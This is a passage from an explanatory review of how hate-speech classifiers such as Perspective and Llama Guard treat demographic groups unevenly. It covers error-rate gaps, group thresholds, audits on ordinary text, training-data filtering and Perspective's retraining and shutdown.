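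Making a model less able to recognise a dialect may not help either. In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025), the techniques reduced accuracy at identifying a tweet's dialect to below 35% in most cases, but the gap in false positive rates between the dialects hardly changed.

### Larger models

The larger Llama Guard 3 model has higher average recall than the smaller one, but its gap in recall between groups is almost as wide, and it is no better at detecting hate against immigrants.

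Jin and colleagues' results by emotion may help explain the results for immigrants. The larger model was more accurate than the smaller one on messages expressing sadness (95%, compared with 76%), annoyance, disgust and anger, but both models classified 82% of messages expressing fear correctly. Fear is one of the main emotions in the hateful messages about immigrants. Fear can't be the whole explanation, because it is also common in hate against Muslims, and the larger model caught 99% of that. Much of the hate against immigrants in the test set calls them a drain on the economy or a threat to national security. Llama Guard may treat such claims as political opinion, but nobody appears to have tested this.

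The two models may also differ in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The larger model needs about 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than a typical desktop computer has.

The evidence that larger models treat demographic groups more evenly is stronger for chatbots. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that smaller and regionally specialised models often treat groups much less evenly than frontier models do. However, that study measured which requests chatbots refuse, which is a different task from classifying hate speech.

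A bigger model can also replace one kind of gap with another. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the four-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B had a narrower religious gap in misses than the much smaller BERT (5.2 points versus 30.9) but a wider one in false alarms (21.1 points versus 5.8). Size is only one possible reason, because BERT had learned from labelled comments while Qwen3-4B followed a written instruction.

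### Definitions and instructions

Models that follow written instructions offer an easier remedy, since an operator can tell them which characteristics to protect. Wang and Song found that some language models missed more hate against women than the same hate against other groups. To test this remedy, they added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex and gender identity among the protected characteristics, to the prompt and repeated the test.

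The definition did not close the gap, but it may have narrowed it somewhat. Hy4 Preview's excess miss rate for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points and DeepSeek Flash's fell from 4.4 to 2.6, while GLM-5.3-Flash's hardly changed. Neither fall was statistically significant. The 95% interval for DeepSeek Flash's change runs from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.5.

The models' stated reasons changed little. Hy4 still missed 27 hateful sentences about women, and for 20 of them it gave the reason that the sentence did not attack a group or was personal. DeepSeek gave one of these reasons for 8 of its 9 remaining misses.

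HateCheck's definition, which mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, made Hy4 worse at detecting hate against immigrants. Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants rose significantly, from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and it missed 13 hateful sentences that it had caught before. The model generated the explanation that the definition did not list immigrants. A definition can therefore make a model miss more hate against a group it omits, and naming a group does not guarantee that the model will catch hate against it.

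This matters for Llama Guard because its operators can supply their own policy. An operator who lists protected groups should test the classifier on each listed group and on groups that the list covers only implicitly. Llama Guard may follow such lists more or less strictly than Hy4.

Wang and colleagues tried a more direct instruction, asking Qwen3-4B to be fair. The religious gap in false alarms fell from 21.1 to 4.7 points, and accuracy on comments about religion rose from 77.5% to 80.5%. However, the gender gap in misses grew from 3.7 to 5.2 points. Instructions can change how errors are distributed across groups, but an operator cannot count on them to reduce every gap.

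Sending uncertain cases to human moderators would not solve the problem Wang and Song found. The models' confidence in wrong answers did not differ systematically between groups, so moderators who reviewed only low-confidence cases would not be especially likely to see the missed hate against women.

### Equal error rates and overall accuracy

Closing the gaps also requires a decision about what should be equal. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of hateful texts and flags 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they are about, but hate makes up 10% of the texts about group A and 40% of those about group B:

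| | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 93.5% | 64% |
| Group B | 89% | 91% |

The two groups have equal error rates, but accuracy is lower for group B, and a flag on a text about group A is four times as likely to be wrong as a flag on a text about group B. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2024) proves that when the share of positive cases differs between groups, a classifier cannot give them both equal error rates and equal accuracy unless its false positive rate equals its false negative rate.

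*What is Fair?* (2019) points out that the gap in accuracy between groups is smallest when the classifier does no better than guessing for any of them, so equal accuracy can mean that every group is treated badly. It proposes measuring how far each group's accuracy falls short of the best that the classifier could achieve for that group. The operator would then choose the setting that makes these shortfalls most equal, considering only settings where no group can gain accuracy without another losing it.

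In *Fairly Accurate*, Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues (2022) give the operator more choice between overall accuracy and evenness across groups. Their training method produces a range of classifiers, from the most accurate to the most even, and leaves out any that another classifier beats on both measures. They tested it on groups defined by the writer's dialect instead of on target groups, but the method works for any division into groups.

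A trade-off of this kind applies only to a classifier that already performs as well as it can. Jin and colleagues' correction showed that Perspective had room to improve, since it narrowed the gap in recall while raising average F1 from 84% to 88%.

### The case for and against group thresholds

The main argument for a single threshold is that it minimises total harm if the scores are well calibrated for every group. Suppose a missed hateful text does λ times as much harm as a wrongly flagged harmless one, and a text has probability p of being hateful. The expected harm is λp if the text is left up and 1 − p if it is flagged. Flagging therefore does less expected harm when p is above 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 if both errors are equally harmful and 0.2 if a miss is four times as harmful. This threshold does not depend on the group, so separate thresholds could only increase the total harm.

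Perspective's scores do not meet this condition. The changes in recall and precision imply that the correction added about 79 flags on messages about women, roughly 85% of which were hateful, and removed about 88 flags on messages about Black people, roughly 60% of which were hateful. The newly flagged messages, which Perspective had let through at the common threshold of 0.5, were therefore more likely to be hateful than the ones no longer flagged. This is strong evidence for a lower threshold for messages about women.

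The same estimate weakens the case for a higher threshold for messages about Black people. Of the 88 messages that were no longer flagged, about 54 were hateful and 34 harmless, so the change created more errors than it removed. The result would be different on a forum where hate is rare, because far more of the messages near the threshold would be harmless.

If a classifier scores "I hate women" lower than "I hate Muslims", applying the same threshold to both can mean treating the same insult differently depending on its target. Separate thresholds for each group can make the treatment of such sentences more consistent. People may object that the same score should have the same consequence for everyone, but users of a platform see only the sentences, not the scores.

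The practical objections are more serious. An operator has to know which group a text is about before choosing a threshold. Jin and colleagues' test set labelled the group, but real posts have no such labels, and Gupta and colleagues note that most earlier work assumed the group was known. One harmless comment in their data, about discrimination in hiring, concerns women and six racial groups. If the threshold were 0.4 for women and 0.6 for Black people, a post about Black women that scored 0.5 would be flagged under the first threshold but not the second. Any program that identifies the target group will also make mistakes, perhaps more for some groups than for others.

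Thresholds also go out of date. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers, so a correction that worked one month could have been wrong the next. An operator that runs a fixed copy of HateBERT or Llama Guard avoids that problem, but still needs labelled examples about each group from its own platform to set thresholds and check them as language changes.

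## Evidence from ordinary text and from systems in use

To expose classifiers' mistakes, researchers wrote, generated or selected most of the texts in the tests described so far. Comments, tweets, film plots and web pages are closer to what classifiers process every day. On these texts, Perspective still gives harmless passages about LGBT people higher scores than average, and Llama Guard wrongly flags comments about race and about religions other than Christianity unusually often. The causes are harder to establish, because ordinary texts about different groups also differ in subject and tone.

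### Wrongful flags on comments, tweets and film plots

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, measured how five moderation services treat harmless text about nine identity categories. The services were Perspective, Google's and OpenAI's moderation services, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's language model Claude with a short moderation prompt. Llama Guard's policy covered sex, crime, weapons, self-harm and drugs as well as hate, so not every flag was for hate.

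The seven datasets contain about 568,000 texts. Four are typical of older moderation research: news comments from Civil Comments, tweets, posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, and the template sentences of Dixon and colleagues. The news comments make up 82% of the texts in these four. The other three are OpenAI's moderation test set, film plots, and summaries of television episodes. The researchers included the plots and summaries because people increasingly use AI to write stories. They counted a plot as harmless if the film was rated PG-13 or milder, and a summary as harmless if the episode was rated TV-14 or milder.

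For services that return flags, the measure is:

Speech suppression = false positive rate for texts about the group ÷ false positive rate for all texts

A value of 2 means that the service wrongly flags harmless text about the group twice as often as harmless text across the whole dataset, including text that mentions a group. For Perspective and Google's service, which return scores, the researchers divided the median score of harmless texts about the group by the median score of all harmless texts.

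In the table, the figure before the slash is for the four older datasets and the figure after it is for the other three.

| Texts about | Perspective (scores) | Google (scores) | Llama Guard (flags) | OpenAI (flags) | Claude (flags) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBT people | 1.58 / 0.93 | 0.70 / 1.23 | 1.42 / 0.98 | 1.35 / 1.64 | 0.92 / 1.32 |
| Straight people | 1.24 / 0.89 | 0.67 / 0.82 | 1.02 / 0.82 | 1.01 / 1.98 | 0.65 / 0.71 |
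| Women | 0.99 / 1.03 | 0.90 / 0.76 | 1.41 / 0.51 | 1.65 / 2.95 | 1.47 / 1.46 |
| Men | 0.98 / 1.22 | 0.83 / 1.58 | 1.33 / 1.49 | 1.59 / 5.05 | 1.35 / 2.96 |
| Non-white people | 0.95 / 1.04 | 0.58 / 0.95 | 2.27 / 0.57 | 1.35 / 2.95 | 1.25 / 1.53 |
| White people | 1.55 / 1.04 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 2.33 / 0.48 | 2.04 / 1.75 | 1.97 / 1.09 |
| Non-Christian religions | 1.28 / 1.19 | 1.20 / 3.58 | 2.05 / 2.35 | 2.19 / 4.35 | 1.80 / 2.26 |
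| Christians | 0.71 / 0.88 | 1.18 / 1.41 | 0.70 / 1.02 | 1.23 / 1.51 | 0.93 / 1.13 |
| Disability | 1.16 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.31 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 2.88 | 0.92 / 1.28 |

Non-Christian religions are the only category with a ratio above 1 for every service on both kinds of text. The other gaps don't consistently disadvantage marginalised groups. On the older datasets, Llama Guard flagged about 20% of all harmless texts, so its ratio of 2.33 for white people means that it flagged almost half of the harmless texts about them. Its ratio for non-white people is nearly the same, which suggests that it often flags discussion of race, whichever group is discussed.

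The largest ratio in the table, 5.05 for men, looks more dramatic than it is. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged only about 3% of the harmless texts in the three newer datasets, so the ratio corresponds to about 16% of those about men, or 72 texts. The researchers also found many of the films about men in Wikipedia's lists of films about brothers, kings, princes and fathers. Such films may simply have more violent plots. (The paper gives Claude's overall false positive rate on the older datasets as 60%. With a ratio of 1.97, that would put its rate for white people above 100%. The paper's counts imply an overall rate of about 31%.)

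Proebsting and colleagues also estimated the effect of each identity category with the others held constant. For Llama Guard, the odds of a wrongful flag were about 5.4 times as high for texts about non-Christian religions and twice as high for texts about LGBT people, but 16% lower for texts about disability. Perspective's scores were higher for texts about LGBT people and lower for texts about women and non-white people.

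The researchers conclude that Perspective treats groups more evenly than the other services, but they measured this by its median scores, which don't show how often it wrongly flagged texts about each group. A median score can rise without any more texts crossing the threshold. OpenAI's service returns both scores and flags, and its results show how far the two measures can differ. In the newer datasets, its median score for harmless texts about LGBT people was a quarter of the overall median, but it wrongly flagged those texts 1.64 times as often as average.

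Perspective's results for LGBT people and women, though limited, match its results on GPT-HateCheck, where it often raised false alarms about gay people and rarely about women. Its result for non-white people doesn't match its many false alarms about Black people on that test, perhaps because the non-white category also includes Asian, Latinx and other groups.

The template sentences add a result on disability that the 2025 audit of commercial services lacked. Perspective's median score for harmless templates with disability terms was 2.92 times the overall median. Jin and colleagues, however, found that Perspective scored sentences about disabled people lower than those about other groups. Their test used mostly hateful sentences, the identity attack score and the phrase "disabled people", while the templates use words such as "blind" and "deaf". A classifier can evidently react to those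 words without recognising hate against disabled people.

Some of the flags counted as false positives may be correct. The researchers read 50 of Llama Guard's false positives from the older datasets and judged that 18 contained biased speech against a named group, which its policy may well prohibit. Politics was another common theme, appearing in 26. Of 50 false positives from the newer datasets, 34 fitted none of the researchers' categories of sensitive content, and many looked entirely benign. Perspective's 1,500 highest-scoring harmless texts included a summary of a children's cartoon in which Peppa Pig and her brother dress up as their parents.

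The services that report categories flagged text about disability as self-harm, text about LGBT and straight identity as sexual content, and text about non-Christian religions as hate. An operator who needs to detect only hate could avoid some of these false alarms by ignoring the other categories.

Concern about Perspective's effect on LGBT speech predates this audit. In 2021, Dias Oliva and colleagues studied the scores Perspective gave to drag queens' posts, and Hartmann and colleagues cite that study as evidence that Perspective over-moderated LGBT content and reclaimed slurs. The study concerned speech by members of a group, and Jigsaw has since retrained the model.

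### Finding hate when it is rare

Hate speech that classifiers miss is harder to study in ordinary posts because so few of those posts are hateful. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 240,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries. Three annotators labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful, and in English only 0.4%.

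The systems' average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, had a mean of 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing research datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. On English text, Perspective scored 95.1% on HateCheck and 10.1% on the tweets. These figures exaggerate how much harder real tweets are to classify, because average precision depends on how common hate is. A random ranking would score above 50% on HateCheck, where most sentences are hateful, but only about 0.4% on English tweets. Perspective ranked tweets far better than chance, but not well enough for most of the tweets it flagged to be hateful.

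When hate is this rare, a classifier that catches 80% of hateful English tweets can wrongly flag at most about 0.3% of harmless ones if at least half of its flags are to be correct. Perspective's lowest false positive rate in the audit of commercial services was 1.2%.

Rarity also changes which differences between groups matter most. Suppose Perspective had the same error rates on real posts as on GPT-HateCheck, and 1% of the posts about each group were hateful:

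| 10,000 posts about | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 97 | about 2,400 |
| Women | 62 | about 300 |

The higher recall for Black people yields 35 more correct flags, but there are also about 2,100 more wrongful ones. Real posts include fewer deliberately difficult cases, so the true numbers of wrongful flags are probably much lower. But the additional wrongful flags outnumber the additional correct ones whenever the two groups' false positive rates differ by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

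Tonneau and colleagues also examined which hateful tweets fell outside the top 1% of scores from the best system for each sample, which was Perspective in ten of the twelve samples. Hate against political groups was overrepresented among these missed tweets in ten samples, and hate based on gender in seven. Hate based on religion was underrepresented in ten, and hate based on race in eight.

This ordering resembles the results on GPT-HateCheck, where Perspective missed much of the hate against women and little of the hate against Muslims and Black people. The confirmation is weak, because seven samples out of twelve is close to what chance would produce and the English sample contains only about 80 hateful tweets. The researchers grouped hate against disabled people with other rare targets, so the tweets cannot show whether Perspective's largest gap on GPT-HateCheck occurs in practice. The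 result for political groups partly reflects a broad definition of hate, which covers insults such as "Greens are vermin".

Many of the highest-scoring tweets were offensive but not hateful, and some of the neutral ones quoted hate speech to question it. The researchers therefore advise against automatic removal. Human review would help, but moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to find more than 80% of the hateful ones. For English-language tweets, that is about 5.1 million a day, or roughly 31 for each hateful one. If they read only 1%, they would find 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets in most samples.

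### How errors could spread to language models

A classifier's mistakes can also affect people who never post on a platform that uses it. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers tested it against other classifiers in 83 of them, and used it to grade language models in 61, measure online discussion in 50, and filter training data in 29. The other 18 were critiques. Researchers also used Perspective's scores as labels to train other classifiers, and sometimes then compared those classifiers' outputs with Perspective's.

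Consider a harmless web page on which a gay man describes his wedding:

1. Perspective gives the page a high toxicity score.
2. An AI developer removes high-scoring pages from its training data, including this one.
3. The developer's language model learns from fewer pages of this kind and becomes worse at writing about gay people's lives.
4. The developer uses Perspective to grade the model. If the model writes about a gay wedding, it may get a high toxicity score. If it avoids the subject, it looks safer.

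Grading the model with the same tool would therefore reward it for the gap that filtering created. Researchers have evidence for each of the first three steps, but not for the whole sequence. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their account of this loop rests on qualitative evidence and their literature review.

The best measurement of the second step found little difference between groups in how often Perspective removed mentions of them. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to English web pages and counted how many mentions of real people each one removed. Perspective removed 0.13% of mentions of Western women, compared with 0.11% for Western men and 0.11% for both women and men from postcolonial backgrounds. A list of sexual words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men.

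Even if a filter removes text about one group at a much higher rate than text about others, the mix of training data may barely change. If 1% of harmless pages are about gay people, and a filter removes 10% of those and 2% of the rest, their share falls only to 0.92%. The loss could matter more if the filter removes particular kinds of text, such as frank discussion of sex or replies to abuse. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted the names of people with Wikipedia pages, which would reveal little about whether a filter does this.

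Evidence on the third step is older. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compared a standard language model with models trained on filtered text. The standard model predicted text about male and female actors roughly equally well. Filtering made predictions worse for both, but more so for female actors, and it worsened predictions more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that detoxification methods also made models worse at continuing text in African American English, and traced the problem to biased toxicity data. Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on current models.

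Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how HateBERT and Llama Guard classify ordinary web text, in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They ran four training-data filters, including HateBERT, and three guard models, including Llama Guard 3-8B, on sentences from the web. Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept about 91% of those a guard model had flagged.

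These figures are not false positive rates, because the comparison of groups covers only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. The researchers also chose the 500 sentences to include many on which the systems disagreed. The annotators weighed the harm of removing a text against the harm of keeping it, whereas Llama Guard checks a text against a written policy.

The selection of sentences may also explain the most extreme result. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. A list of sexual words had flagged 99.3% of the same sentences, so many may have been sexual. HateBERT flagged only 0.4% of them. A developer that used HateBERT to filter training data and Llama Guard to check a chatbot's replies might therefore suppress different text at each stage.

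### Retraining and the end of Perspective

Perspective's scores for the same text changed over time. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Perspective had rated 21,744 of the openings toxic by September 2020, but it rated only 11,676 toxic in February 2023, a fall of 46%.

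Changes to Perspective also altered comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had used Perspective to grade 37 models at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs about six months after the benchmark's release, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. The main toxicity measure for one method of reducing toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, and the researchers found no announcement that would explain the drop.

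None of these figures is broken down by target group, so it is unknown whether retraining narrowed the gaps between groups, widened them or left them unchanged.

Hartmann and colleagues released scores that they collected from a late version of the system between May and August 2026, with a date for each query. The archive includes scores for Civil Comments, the HateDay tweets and the template sentences of Dixon and colleagues, so researchers can still calculate error rates by group on these texts, at any threshold and for six different scores.

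Even with the archive, researchers would need access to the service to swap an identity term in a new sentence, test a newly coined slur or check a surprising score. Earlier versions of the model are already unavailable, so if researchers cannot reproduce an old result from the archive, the original study may have been wrong or the model may have changed. The archive contains record identifiers instead of texts, and some of the original posts may disappear from their platforms.

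Jigsaw attributes Perspective's closure partly to lower demand for a standalone tool. Operators that still need one will have to choose a replacement, which will have its own pattern of errors. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, and its developers warn that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's moderation service is free but, like Perspective, can change without users knowing. Switching tools therefore won't necessarily make moderation more even, and operators will need to measure the gaps between groups again.

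### What outsiders cannot see

Large platforms also run private classifiers, which may be better or worse than the public ones. Tonneau and colleagues point out that platforms can use information outside researchers lack, such as a user's history, the surrounding conversation and reports from other users. This could help a classifier distinguish a reclaimed slur from an attack, but outsiders cannot check whether it does. Platforms' transparency reports either omit detailed accuracy figures or present them in ways that are hard to interpret.

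When a platform uses a public classifier, the platform's threshold and its moderators' decisions can change the outcome. If the classifier wrongly flags 20% of harmless posts about one group and 5% of those about another, moderators who correct every mistake would prevent any wrongful removals, though posts might still be delayed. If the moderators share the classifier's bias, the gap would remain. Reviewing flagged posts won't catch hate that the classifier missed, unless users report it.

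The harm done by a missed insult also depends partly on how many people see it, but Tonneau and colleagues had no data on views. Measuring how unevenly moderation affects groups would require a platform to release a random sample of its posts, including removed ones, with the classifier's score, the moderators' decision and the number of views for each.
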